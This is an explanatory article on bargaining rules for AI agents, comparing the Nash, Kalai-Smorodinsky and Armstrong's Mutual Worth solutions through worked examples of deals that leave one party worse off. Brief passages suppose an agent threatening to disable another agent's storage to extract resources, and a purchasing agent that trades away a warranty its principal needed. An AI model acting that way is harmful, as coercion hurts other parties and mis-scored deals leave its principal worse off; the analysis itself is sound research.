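# Bargaining between AI systems, and when a deal leaves one party worse off

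## What a bargain between AI agents is, and what "worse off" is measured against

Parties bargain when they could gain by cooperating but disagree about which way of cooperating is best. A firm and a union bargain over wages, and two states bargain over a tariff. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own actions, can bargain too. An agent may haggle over a price for its user, divide computing time with another agent, or agree with another agent that both will pursue a blend of their goals from then on. In each case, some rule has to pick one of the many possible deals. Only some rules guarantee that every party does at least as well as it would have without a deal, so an agent that follows a rule faithfully can still end up worse off than if it had walked away.

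### Utilities, deals and the default point

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a party likes better. The mathematician John Nash used such numbers in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which began the modern theory of bargaining. His example is a Mr. Smith who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac tomorrow, depending on a coin toss. The utility of that prospect is half the utility of the Buick plus half the utility of the Cadillac. An average like this, which weights each outcome's utility by its probability, is called an expected utility.

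If you multiply all of Mr. Smith's utilities by three, or add seven to each, they still describe the same preferences. So a "10" for one person can't be compared with a "10" for another until someone adopts a convention for comparing them. This matters a good deal when a rule adds different people's utilities together.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth 12 to him in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 6 to him in total. The book is worth 4 to Jack but only 2 to Bill, and the pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack. Each possible exchange can be plotted as a point, with Bill's resulting utility on one axis and Jack's on the other. Bill and Jack can also agree to toss a coin to choose between two exchanges. Varying the odds of such a lottery gives every point on the straight line between the two exchanges,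 so the set of possible deals is convex.

If Bill and Jack agree on nothing, they keep what they brought, for a payoff of 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. This outcome is called the default point, or disagreement point, and is closely related to what negotiators call the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that any party can bring about the default by refusing a deal, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. A deal must therefore give each party at least its default payoff, a requirement called individual rationality. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's payoff to 24 and Jack's to 11.

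### Pareto optimal deals and Pareto improvements

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two easily confused terms named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One outcome is a strict Pareto improvement on another if no party does worse and at least one does better. An outcome is Pareto optimal within a set if nothing else in the set is a strict Pareto improvement on it.

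Suppose the default is (2, 2) and three deals are available: A at (3, 3), B at (4, 4) and C at (8, 1).

- A is a Pareto improvement on the default, but it is not Pareto optimal, since both parties prefer B.
- B is a Pareto improvement on the default and is also Pareto optimal.
- C is Pareto optimal, because any move away from it costs the first party something. The second party nevertheless gets 1, and it would have had 2 with no deal at all.

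Pareto optimality compares a deal only with the other deals on offer, not with the default, so knowing that C is "efficient" doesn't help a negotiator decide whether to sign it.

### Two rules that respect the default, and one that ignores it

Write d₁ and d₂ for the two default payoffs and x₁ and x₂ for what a deal gives. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the gains,

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂), over all deals with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂.

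Without the side condition, a deal in which both parties lost 3 could count as a success, because the product would be +9.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution needs one more ingredient, the utopia point (Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration point). Its coordinates, u₁ and u₂, are the most that each party could get from any deal that leaves the other at or above its default. The solution is the best deal at which both parties obtain the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

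(x₁ − d₁) / (u₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (u₂ − d₂).

On a graph, a straight line runs from the default point toward the utopia point and stops at the edge of the set of deals. Every point on that line is at least as good as the default for both parties, so both rules satisfy individual rationality by construction.

Kıbrıs works through a case in which the two rules disagree. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff rate t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will impose on imports from the Union during accession. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t, and with no deal each gets 0. The square root makes the frontier (the outer edge of the set of deals) lopsided, because the candidate gains much more from the first increases in the tariff than from later ones. The Nash solution maximises (1 − t)√t, which gives t = 1/3, with a utility of 0.67 for the Union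 and 0.58 for the candidate. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 1 for both, so their utilities must be equal. Solving 1 − t = √t gives t ≈ 0.38 and a utility of about 0.62 for each.

A third rule maximises the sum of the utilities. Here the sum, 1 − t + √t, peaks at t = 1/4, where the Union gets 0.75 and the candidate gets 0.50. Neither is worse off than its default, since both defaults are 0. But suppose the candidate's existing arrangements are worth 0.55 to it.

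| Rule | Default (0, 0) | Default (0, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.67, 0.58) | (0.38, 0.79) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.62, 0.62) | (0.37, 0.79) |
| Largest sum | (0.75, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.50) |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both move in the candidate's favour. The deal with the largest sum does not change, and the candidate now loses 0.05 by accepting it. As Kıbrıs notes, the formula for the sum does not include the default point, so the rule of choosing the largest sum violates individual rationality. Considering only deals at or above the default fixes this, but it creates a different rule.

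Weighting the sum does not solve the problem. In the four-point example, a weight of w on the first party and 1 − w on the second selects the damaging deal C whenever w is above 3/7, which includes equal weights. Rescaling one party's utilities has the same effect as weighting them. Multiplying all of Bill's utilities by three does not change his preferences, but the largest sum now comes from giving him every object, and Jack's utility falls from 6 to 0. The Nash solution stays the same because tripling Bill's utilities triples every product.

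Some set of weights will usually pick out a deal that leaves no party worse off, but it is hard to know which set. Wei Dai, commenting on Stuart Armstrong's post *Gains from trade* (2013), observed that one generally has to choose the Pareto improvement first and then work backwards to the weights that would have selected it. In the post, Armstrong proposed a summing rule for agents, the Mutual Worth solution, and accepted that it sometimes leaves a party below its default.

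Nash showed that only his bargaining rule meets four conditions: the deal is Pareto optimal, parties in symmetric positions are treated equally, the scale of the utilities does not matter, and the chosen deal stays the same when other deals are removed. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) objected to the last condition and replaced it with the requirement that a party should not lose when the set of deals grows and the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. Economists still argue over which condition is more reasonable, but the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules does not affect who ends up below the default.

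### Three baselines for "worse off"

All of this takes the default point as given. Nash could do so because he assumed early in his paper that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that assumption, refusing a deal leaves things as they are. Without it, "what each party gets if there is no deal" can mean at least three things.

The first baseline is the status quo, meaning what each party holds before anyone says anything. It is the obvious choice for Bill and Jack and for most trade in ordinary goods.

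A threat creates another possible baseline. Suppose one agent controls 10 units of storage and a second agent can disable 6 of them. The second agent demands 4 units in exchange for leaving the rest alone, and the first agent agrees, keeping 6. The first agent has lost 4 units compared with the status quo, but gained 2 compared with the outcome if the threat were carried out. Armstrong thinks the difference between a threat and an offer depends on the default, since a credible threat worsens the recipient's starting position and a credible offer improves it, but he leaves open how to establish the default. A rule that uses the post-threat outcome as the default guarantees the first agent only the 4 units it would have left after the threat was carried out, and gives the second agent a reason to make threats.

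The remaining baseline is the outcome the parties would have reached by acting separately, each as well as it could. Sometimes this outcome is clear. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town at 3. Acting separately, each fund cleans its own town and gets 30,000 units. If both gave to the climate instead, each would get 40,000. Standard game theory predicts with some confidence that, without an agreement, each would clean its own town, so an agreement to give to the climate plainly improves on the baseline for both.

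In the game of Chicken, it is far less clear what "worse off" should be measured against. Each of two players can dare or swerve. In the version that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, a player who dares against one who swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both dare they get −9 each. Suppose the players are offered a coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, which is worth 3 to each in expectation. If both would otherwise have dared, the toss improves each player's expected payoff by 12. But a player who expected to dare while the other swerved would expect to lose 2 by agreeing. Both players may expect this at once, in which case neither will agree, even though they cannot both be right. Asking them what they expect does not help much, since each has a reason to claim the more favourable forecast.

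The usual formal minimum, what a player can secure alone, is too low to settle whether a deal leaves someone worse off. A player who swerves is sure of at least 1, so any deal worth 1 or more to each player is individually rational, including deals that both players would consider a loss based on their own forecasts. This problem motivates the work on safe Pareto improvements, which are commitments designed to leave every party at least as well off as they would have been without them, however the game would have gone.

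### Whose loss, and judged when

An AI agent usually bargains for a person or organisation, called its principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a 2024 conference paper, uses the term "delegation games" for situations with several principals and several agents, such as personal assistants scheduling a meeting with one another or autonomous vehicles sharing roads. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, assume that each principal trusts its representative's skill and would by default just tell it to play the game as best it can.

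Even a skilled agent can leave its principal worse off if it has the wrong utility function. Suppose that a purchasing agent scores every deal by price alone. It may accept a discount in exchange for giving up a warranty that its principal needed, and the deal would still be a gain by the agent's own utility function. A theorem that no agent falls below its default applies to the utilities as written, so it protects the principal only as far as those utilities match what the principal cares about.

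Even when each agent's goals closely match those of the people it serves, the outcome can be bad for those people if several agents interact. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that each supply one part of a service. The quality of the service, from 0 to 7, is that of the weaker part. People care only about this quality. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a small bonus for supplying the lower part. The only equilibrium (a combination of choices from which neither agent gains by deviating alone) is quality 0, and the bonus can be arbitrarily small if there are enough quality levels. The default point is therefore about as bad as it can be for the people served, and a deal between the agents would be worth a lot to them.

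Whether a deal leaves a party worse off also depends on when it is judged. If the default is again (2, 2) and two parties agree to toss a coin between (8, 1) and (1, 8), each expects 4.5, so both gain ex ante (before the toss). Ex post (after the toss), one of them holds 1 and is worse off than under the default. Nash allowed for this, writing that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. His formula and the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula both use expected utilities, so they guarantee only that neither party loses ex ante.

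In a wider sense of "ex ante", a party chooses a bargaining rule before it knows whom it will meet. It might then accept a rule under which it loses from some encounters, even in expectation, because it expects to gain more from others. Armstrong defends his rule this way. A promise that "nobody loses" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it covers each outcome, each deal, or only the average over many deals.

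### What is different about AI agents

Most of these problems are old, and people get by with the crude safeguard of being able to refuse a deal. A shopkeeper who knows no bargaining theory still turns down a trade that would ruin her. Several features of AI agents weaken or remove that safeguard.

Designers can give an agent an explicit goal and rule for dealing with other agents, and the agent may then apply the rule thousands of times without asking its user. The user had her chance to refuse when she installed the software. If the rule doesn't guarantee against loss, there may be no one else involved in the bargaining who can.

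Agents may also read each other's code, whereas people cannot read each other's minds. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation. The program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both cooperate and neither gains by switching to another program. But a single differing line of code ends the cooperation. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does.

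When AI agents can verify each other's decision procedures, they can make credible promises that would be empty between people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this also makes threats more credible, and so makes aggressive commitments more tempting. Transparency also doesn't settle which of several possible agreements the agents should aim for. Each may hold out for the one that is slightly better for itself, and the result may be good for neither.

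Finally, agents might merge their goals. Armstrong proposed that two agents who meet should put their utility functions on a common scale, add them, and both maximise the total from then on. An agent that has done this no longer compares later decisions with its old default, because its original utility function is now only part of what it maximises. How much it can lose depends on the common scale used.

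## Worked examples in which maximising a sum takes from one party

Armstrong designed the Mutual Worth solution to deal with unequal power. In *Gains from trade* he describes an earlier project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to find a single way to settle negotiations or merge rival moral theories. The researchers thought everyone should maximise a weighted sum of the different utility functions, but every way of choosing the weights had some defect. The scheme with the most good properties, which Armstrong calls very silly, scored each party's best attainable outcome as 1 and its worst as 0.

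That scheme does not account for what each party contributes. Armstrong imagines a meeting between the New Republic, which commands the fleets and factories of a whole galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. If both are scored from 0 to 1, the slug's wishes count as much as the Republic's, and a large part of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying them, which the Republic would never agree to.

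### How the Mutual Worth solution sets its scale

On Armstrong's account, what an agent really offers in a trade is influence over its own decisions. If it adds your utility function to its own, it'll start making choices that you like better. So he measures each party's utility by how much that party would value control of the other's decisions:

1. Score the default point as 0 for both parties.
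2. Find each party's utopia point, which is what it would get if it controlled the other party's decisions, and score that as 1.
3. Rescale everything else to match, add the two utilities, and have both parties maximise the total.

With d for a party's default payoff, u for its payoff at the utopia point and x for what a deal gives it, the rule picks the deal with the largest value of

(x₁ − d₁) / (u₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂) / (u₂ − d₂).

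Each fraction is one party's scaled payoff. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, a 2019 post, describes the denominator as the most utility a party would give up to go from the default to controlling all the decisions.

The fractions look like the ones in the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula. Armstrong treats the two utopia points as the same, but they differ under the definition that Kıbrıs uses, which counts only deals that leave the other party at or above its default. Armstrong's utopia point can include taking everything the other party owns.

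Suppose that the galaxy is worth a trillion leaves and that both parties value leaves linearly (each extra leaf is worth as much as the last). The Republic has one leaf to gain from controlling the slug, so one leaf is worth 1 on its scale. The slug has a trillion leaves to gain, so one leaf is worth a trillionth on its scale. The Republic's utility function therefore makes up almost all of the total. Armstrong is content with this, since it reflects how much power each side has. But the rule also transfers the slug's leaf to the Republic, because doing so raises the total by almost 1. A commenter on the post worked out that the slug keeps its leaf only if losing it would hurt the slug more than gaining a galaxy of leaves would benefit it.

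### The losses Armstrong accepts

Armstrong's own example of a loss is a deal with scaled payoffs of (1/2, −1/4). Its total is 1/4, which is more than the total of 0 at the default, so the rule selects it if no other deal has a larger total. This can happen even when another deal would benefit both parties. For example, a deal worth 0.1 to each party has a total of only 0.2, so the rule still selects the first deal. Between these two deals, the Nash solution selects the one worth 0.1 to each, because it excludes any deal that leaves a party below the default.

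Armstrong gives two reasons for accepting this. First, a party that doesn't know whom it will meet should gain more from such deals than it loses. Second, losses should be rare. Neither party can score above 1, and the total can't be below 0, so the chosen deal must lie in a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). He says that if a few deals are placed at random in this triangle, the one with the largest total will very likely benefit both parties.

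If deals are spread evenly over the triangle, a single random deal harms someone half the time. The best of three harms someone about 18% of the time, and the best of five about 8%. So Armstrong is right if deals are spread that way. A commenter doubted that they are, arguing that deals become scarcer the better they are for both sides, and that a given negotiation tends to have either many good deals or none.

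The triangle also gives Armstrong's bound on losses. The total is at least 0 and the other party scores at most 1, so neither party can score below −1. A party can therefore lose at most as much as it could have gained, measured in its own scaled utility.

This guarantee is strong for the Republic, which could gain only a leaf and so can lose no more than the equivalent of a leaf. It protects the slug much less, because the slug could have gained a galaxy, and losing everything it owns is well within the bound.

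### Three cases in numbers

A commenter proposed a test in which Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100. All they can do is give money to each other, and both value money linearly.

Alice could gain at most $1,100 by controlling Bob, so each dollar is worth 1/1,100 on her scale. Bob could gain at most $1,000, so each dollar is worth 1/1,000 on his. Each dollar moved from Alice to Bob therefore raises the total, and maximising the total leaves Alice with nothing. Her scaled payoff is −1,000/1,100, or about −0.91, and Bob's is 1, for a total of about 0.09. If Alice had started with the extra $100 instead, she would have ended up with all the money.

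The Nash solution keeps both parties at the default, because any transfer would put one of them below it, which the solution does not permit.

Armstrong replied that people don't value money linearly, and gave different utilities for the same sums. Alice scores 1 for having all $2,100, 0 for her own $1,000 and −1 for having nothing. Bob scores 1 for having everything, 0 for his own $1,100 and only −0.5 for having nothing. Both utilities are linear between these points, with a kink at the default. Giving everything to Bob now totals 0, the same as doing nothing, and giving everything to Alice totals 0.5, so maximising the sum takes all the money from Bob, the richer party.

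Bob loses $1,100 here, although the most he could have gained was $1,000. This doesn't violate the bound, because measured in his own utility he loses 0.5 and could have gained 1. The bound limits a loss in dollars only if you know how the party values dollars. If Bob's utility were linear in dollars, he could never lose more than $1,000, though Armstrong found a utility function for Alice under which he would lose $999.99.

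In this second case, the Nash solution with plain transfers again leaves both parties where they started. But Nash also allowed lotteries, and Bob now values a dollar gained about twice as much as a dollar lost, so gambling appeals to him. The Nash solution is then a lottery that gives all the money to Alice with probability 7/12 and to Bob with probability 5/12. It is worth 1/6 to Alice and 1/8 to Bob on their scales, so both expect to gain, although one of them will end up with no money.

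Wei Dai's example shows that one party can lose out even when neither is richer. Alice and Bob each own 1 unit of a divisible resource. Alice values it linearly. Bob values his first unit as she does, but values anything beyond that at only a ninth of the rate, and has no use for more than 1.9 units. The most that Bob could gain over his default is therefore 0.1, against 1 for Alice, so the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Beyond his first unit, each unit moved from Alice to Bob lowers her utility by 1 and raises his scaled utility by 10/9, so the rule moves resources to him until he has 1.9 units and she has 0.1. Alice loses 0.9, while Bob gains only 0.1 before scaling. Under the Nash solution, each would keep 1 unit.

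| Case | Outcome under Mutual Worth | Scaled payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $1,100, linear | Bob has everything | −0.91, 1 | No transfer |
| $1,000 and $1,100, kinked | Alice has everything | 1, −0.5 | No transfer, or a 7/12 to 5/12 lottery |
| 1 unit each, Bob's utility flattens | Bob has 1.9, Alice 0.1 | −0.9, 1 | No transfer |

Armstrong confirmed Wei Dai's calculation, but traced the result to Bob's low utopia point rather than to diminishing returns as such. He pointed out that a sharp jump in utility can shift the split in the opposite direction. If Alice's utility jumps to 2 once she has 1.05 units and stays there, moving 0.05 of a unit from Bob to Alice gains her 1 and loses him 0.5, so Alice ends with 1.05 units and Bob with 0.95.

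When both parties value resources linearly, the rule favours whoever has less to gain from controlling the other, because each unit counts for more on that party's scale. Kinks and jumps in a party's utility function can reverse this. In the last example, Alice had more to gain than Bob (1 against 0.1, before scaling), and the rule still favoured her.

### Why a sum usually lands on an end

In the linear case, the possible splits of the $2,100 form a straight line when plotted with Alice's scaled payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other. The sum of the two payoffs changes at a constant rate along the line, so it is highest at one end unless the slope makes every point tie. Maximising the sum therefore almost always leads to a split at one end of the line. The discussion under the post links this to the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which a linear quantity reaches its maximum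 at a corner of the permitted region.

Wei Dai pointed out that if the line passes through the region where both parties gain and extends beyond it in both directions, then each end leaves one party below the default, and the rule will pick one of those ends.

The same thing happens even when Alice and Bob can gain by working together, instead of only passing money between them. Suppose they can earn a further $500 this way, and can divide the resulting $2,600 however they like. Alice could now gain at most $1,600 and Bob at most $1,500.

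| Division (Alice, Bob) | Alice's scaled payoff | Bob's scaled payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600, $0 | 1.000 | −0.733 | 0.267 |
| $1,250, $1,350 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.323 |
| $0, $2,600 | −0.625 | 1.000 | 0.375 |

When the sum is maximised, Alice joins a profitable venture and loses her $1,000. The Nash solution splits the profit equally, so each party gains $250.

Armstrong answered that such straight lines are likely to be short in practice, because real parties have diminishing returns. If Alice and Bob each value money by its square root and there is no joint venture, the rule still takes about $70 from Alice, rather than $1,000. The Nash solution still takes nothing from her.

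Money also tends to flatten the outer edge of the set of possible deals. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that this edge becomes completely flat when two parties both value some resource linearly and each has enough of it to pay for any change in the deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then agree, because both maximise the surplus and split it equally. These conditions describe ordinary trade fairly well when businesses trade amounts that are small compared with their wealth, and they are the conditions in which a scaled sum does worst.

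A commenter took this as a reason to prefer rules like Nash's, which tend to pick a point in the middle of a line. Armstrong asked why the middle was better. He argued that a utility function already includes its owner's dislike of risk, so an even chance of either end should be worth as much to a party as the midpoint. His reply assumes that a party is about as likely to be on the winning end as on the losing one.

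### Choosing the weights afterwards

Wei Dai's remark about working backwards to the weights was part of a general conclusion that a rule can't be relied on to leave no one worse off unless it is explicitly designed to. Yet *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a 2018 post, notes that every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum, provided you can choose how to break ties. This raises the question of why we can't just choose weights that leave no one worse off.

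In the square-root case, the rule leaves Alice with exactly her $1,000 if her scaled utility gets a weight of about 1.07 for every 1 given to Bob's. At a lower weight she loses money, and at a higher one Bob does. You find this weight by deciding that Alice should keep $1,000 and then solving for it. Nobody would arrive at it by thinking about fairness or power. This method fails in the joint venture, where any choice of weights either sends all the money to one side or makes every division tie, in which case a further rule is needed to pick one.

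The 2018 post also distinguishes individual methods of setting scales, which scale each utility function without looking at the others, from collective methods, which let each party's scale depend on the other parties' utilities too. The post classes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as collective, and Mutual Worth as individual if each party's default point is set individually. An individual method cannot adjust one party's weight in response to the fact that the deal it selects would ruin the other.

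*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) analyses a rule closely related to Armstrong's that rescales each party's utility to run from zero to one and then maximises the sum. With two parties, the Nash solution always lies between that rule's choice and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, according to Rachmilevitch (2015) in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem*. The tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country fits this pattern.

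*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's rule can be derived from a condition that protects each party against loss. Replacing Pareto optimality with this condition, individual rationality, in Nash's four conditions gives the same solution.

### Do strong parties usually win?

Several commenters thought Armstrong's rule would mostly transfer wealth from the weak to the strong. One found this realistic and expected the slug to lose its leaf soon. Armstrong agreed that the more powerful party takes everything if everyone values every resource equally and linearly, but he saw no evidence for the claim beyond that case. He said a slug could easily have a utility function that would lead to it getting a second leaf.

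The commenter replied that this was impossible if the Republic has diminishing returns. Gaining one leaf is worth 1 to the Republic by definition, so losing one must lower its score by more than 1, and the slug can never score more than 1 in return. Armstrong answered, correctly, that the commenter had simply chosen a Republic that minds losing a leaf more than it enjoys gaining one, but the same is true of most parties with diminishing returns.

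Armstrong's more general argument builds on *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), which showed that a party that lies about its preferences can steer the rule to almost any outcome the rule permits. There must therefore be honest weak parties whose real preferences would do the same. This establishes that weak parties can win, but not how often they do.

Another commenter tried to show a bias with the example of a treasure hunt. Together, Alice and Bob can find a large hoard. Alone, Alice would find nothing and Bob would find a smaller hoard. Suppose the smaller hoard is worth a third as much to Bob as the large one. The large hoard then counts for 1 on Alice's scale and 1.5 on Bob's, so Alice gets an object only if its share of the hoard's value is at least 1.5 times as large for her as for him. If their tastes are similar, Bob gets everything. If their tastes were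 identical and the hoard were divisible, the Nash solution would give Alice a third of it.

Nobody in the treasure hunt ends up worse off, although the complaint about how the rule shares out gains is a good one. Alice can't lose because she starts with nothing, and the rule can only take from a party what that party brings to the deal. Bob can't lose either, because the rule would take more than two-thirds of the hoard's value from him only if Alice valued those objects at more than the whole hoard.

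Armstrong and the commenter also disagreed about what real dealings are like. Armstrong thought that tastes vary a lot and the gains from trade are immense, so lopsided outcomes should be rare. The commenter answered that most encounters resemble two strangers passing in the street, with little to offer each other except the contents of a wallet. When the stakes are small and the goods are interchangeable, utilities are also roughly linear and similar across agents. Armstrong replied that the weights were meant to cover all future dealings between two parties, not a single encounter.

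Neither had data, and part of the argument is about what "strong" means. The rule often favours the party with less to gain from the other. Among parties with similar tastes, that is the richer one. But in Wei Dai's example, Bob was no richer than Alice and took most of what she had because he was easily satisfied. Another commenter imagined a slug that cares almost exclusively about its own leaf. If the slug were even more self-centred than the Republic, its preferences would count for more than the Republic's in the total, although the bound would still protect the Republic.

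### Is it still trade?

One commenter objected that a rule doesn't describe what people mean by "trade" if it can leave someone worse off. Another, who had already raised the problem of power with Armstrong in person, suggested a name other than "bargaining", since it seemed strange to define the point at which a party would walk away and then allow "bargains" below it.

Armstrong replied that anyone can restrict the rule to deals that improve on the default for both parties. He treated this as a separate bargaining solution, and expected it to do worse on average. The restriction does prevent the losses, since no money changes hands in the $1,000 and $1,100 example, and each party keeps 1 unit in Wei Dai's example. In the joint venture, however, the restricted rule still picks an extreme among the remaining deals. Alice keeps her $1,000, and Bob takes the entire $500 they earned together.

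## Arguments for accepting a rule under which one sometimes loses

Armstrong's rule sometimes leaves a party worse off. He accepts this because he expects a party that doesn't know whom it will meet to gain more than it loses. The argument is short, and whether it works depends on how little the party knows.

### The mirror-image argument

In any encounter, with utilities scaled as in the Mutual Worth solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest available deal of the form (h, h), while the Mutual Worth solution is the deal (x, y) with the largest total. Since (h, h) is also available, x + y is at least 2h.

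Suppose you are equally likely to be in either party's position in this encounter. Under Armstrong's rule you get x half the time and y the other half, so you get (x + y)/2 on average. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution you get h in either position, and h is never more than (x + y)/2.

In the earlier choice between deals worth (1/2, −1/4) and (0.1, 0.1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives you 0.1 every time. Armstrong's rule gives you 1/2 in one encounter and −1/4 when the roles are reversed, for an average of 0.125.

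Armstrong makes the same argument against restricting the rule to deals that benefit both parties. If (1/2, −1/4) is the only deal on offer, the restricted rule leaves you at 0. You avoid losing 1/4 but miss the chance to gain 1/2, so you forgo an average of 1/8 per encounter. He adds that the restricted rule can't have a negative expected value, so the unrestricted one can't either.

Some of the advantage of summing doesn't require anyone to lose. Suppose the best deals lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.4) and from there to (1, 0).

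| Rule | You get | You get in the mirror image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Nash | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Mutual Worth | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 |

Here the restricted variant picks the same deal as the full rule. An argument for adding utilities therefore does not by itself justify letting parties fall below the default, and Armstrong needs an argument for each.

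### Alice meets Carol or Dave

Wei Dai replied that Armstrong should formalise the argument to find out what it assumes, and gave a case in which it fails. Alice expects to meet Carol or Dave, and each is equally likely. Carol has slightly more than Alice, Dave has almost nothing, and all three value resources linearly. Since the rule gives everything to the richer of two linear parties, Alice is as likely to lose all she has as to gain almost nothing.

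If Alice has 100 units, Carol 101 and Dave 1, Alice loses 49.5 units on average. Under the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or the restricted variant, she would lose nothing.

Armstrong agreed that Alice should prefer any of those three rules in this case, but replied that someone who knows this much about her future partners can pick the rule that suits her, and that the result changes if Dave is only slightly poorer than Alice. The last point isn't quite right with equal odds, because Alice still loses half a unit on average if Dave has 99 units.

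If she is as likely to win as to lose, she comes out behind on average, because she wins only against partners who have less than she does. A win therefore gains her less than her own holdings, while a loss takes all of them. If her partners' holdings are spread evenly between 0 and 200 units, she loses an average of 25 units per encounter. To come out ahead, she needs to meet poorer partners much more often than richer ones.

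### Adding payoffs from different scales

The algebra in the mirror-image argument is correct, so the problem must be in what x and y measure. Because the rule rescales Alice's utility for each partner, a scaled payoff of 1 can equal one unit of her original utility in one encounter and thousands in the next.

Suppose Alice has two encounters and starts each with 100 units. Everyone values resources linearly.

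| Partner's holdings | Alice's result in units | Alice's scaled payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10,000 | −100 | −0.01 |
| Total | −99 | +0.99 |

Alice has done well on the scaled figures, but she has lost 99 units overall. The scaled total is misleading because it counts her gain of one unit a hundred times as heavily as her loss of a hundred.

A commenter on Armstrong's post made this objection in general terms, arguing that a party that is stronger in an encounter faces it on one scale and its mirror image on another, so averaging x and y has no meaning for that party. Armstrong replied that a party could face both the encounter and its mirror image at a high scale, and both at a low scale, which would make the average meaningful. He accepted that settling the matter would require a proper prior (a starting set of probabilities) over the other parties' utilities, and that specific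 counterexamples are easy to find.

### What the party must not know

Armstrong's argument works if your prior makes you as likely to face any encounter as its mirror image, at each size of stake. Your stake is the amount you could gain from controlling the other party, measured in your own unscaled utility. Your real gain is your scaled payoff times your stake.

In the earlier deal (1/2, −1/4), one party gains half its stake and the other loses a quarter of its own. If your stake is 8 units in both the encounter and its mirror image, you gain 4 in one and lose 2 in the other, for an average gain of 1. If your stake is 8 when you win but 20 when you lose, you gain 4 and lose 5, for an average loss of half a unit. Among linear parties, your stake is always larger when you lose, because the partners who take from you are the ones who have more than you do.

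Armstrong assumed maximum ignorance about whom you might meet, what they can do and what they value. To show why the size of a party's stake might not predict who wins, he imagined a party that can produce ten million different goods and meets someone who wants only one of them and offers only one other. The outcome then depends on how each side values those two goods and how well each can make them, so even a very powerful party could get the better or the worse side of a lopsided deal.

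That is a reasonable picture of trade in specialised goods, but not of dealings over money, computing time or anything else that most agents want for similar reasons. It also leaves out what an agent knows about itself. A purchasing agent knows its budget, and as one commenter said, most agents will have a rough idea of where they stand relative to their likely partners. An agent that is among the poorest has no reason to treat rich and poor partners as equally likely.

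Another commenter compared the assumption to the two-envelopes paradox, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one envelope reasons that the other is equally likely to hold double or half as much, so switching always seems better. The mistake is to assume even odds whatever the amount in hand. Similarly, a party can't assume that it is as likely to meet a richer partner as a poorer one whatever its own wealth, because the richest party never meets a richer one.

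### Choosing from behind a veil

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi made an argument with a similar structure for a different purpose. He asked how someone would rank societies if she had an equal chance of being any of their members, and concluded that she would prefer the one with the highest average utility. Philosophers call this kind of thought experiment a veil of ignorance.

Harsanyi stipulates the equal chance because he wants to know what an impartial person would choose. Armstrong's party pursues its own interests, so the argument applies to it only if it believes the chance is equal. An agent that knows it is poor can agree that an impartial judge would favour a rule and still have good reason to reject it.

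Harsanyi's observer can also compare what an outcome is worth to one person with what it's worth to another. In Pivato's version of the argument, the best rule depends on whether such comparisons are possible. People choose one bargaining rule for a random sequence of future problems, and each expects to be equally likely to occupy each role. If their utilities share a common unit, they prefer the rule that maximises the unscaled sum of utilities. Scaling each utility from 0 to 1 and maximising the sum is best only among rules that ignore the original units, and Pivato proves this only for a certain class of random sequences.

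Alice doesn't need to ignore her own units, because she knows that 100 units are worth more to her than 1, whoever she meets. Pivato's scaled rule is also limited to deals that everyone prefers to the status quo, because he assumes that a bargain needs unanimous consent. His theorem therefore supports something close to Armstrong's restricted variant, and gives no reason to let a party fall below its default.

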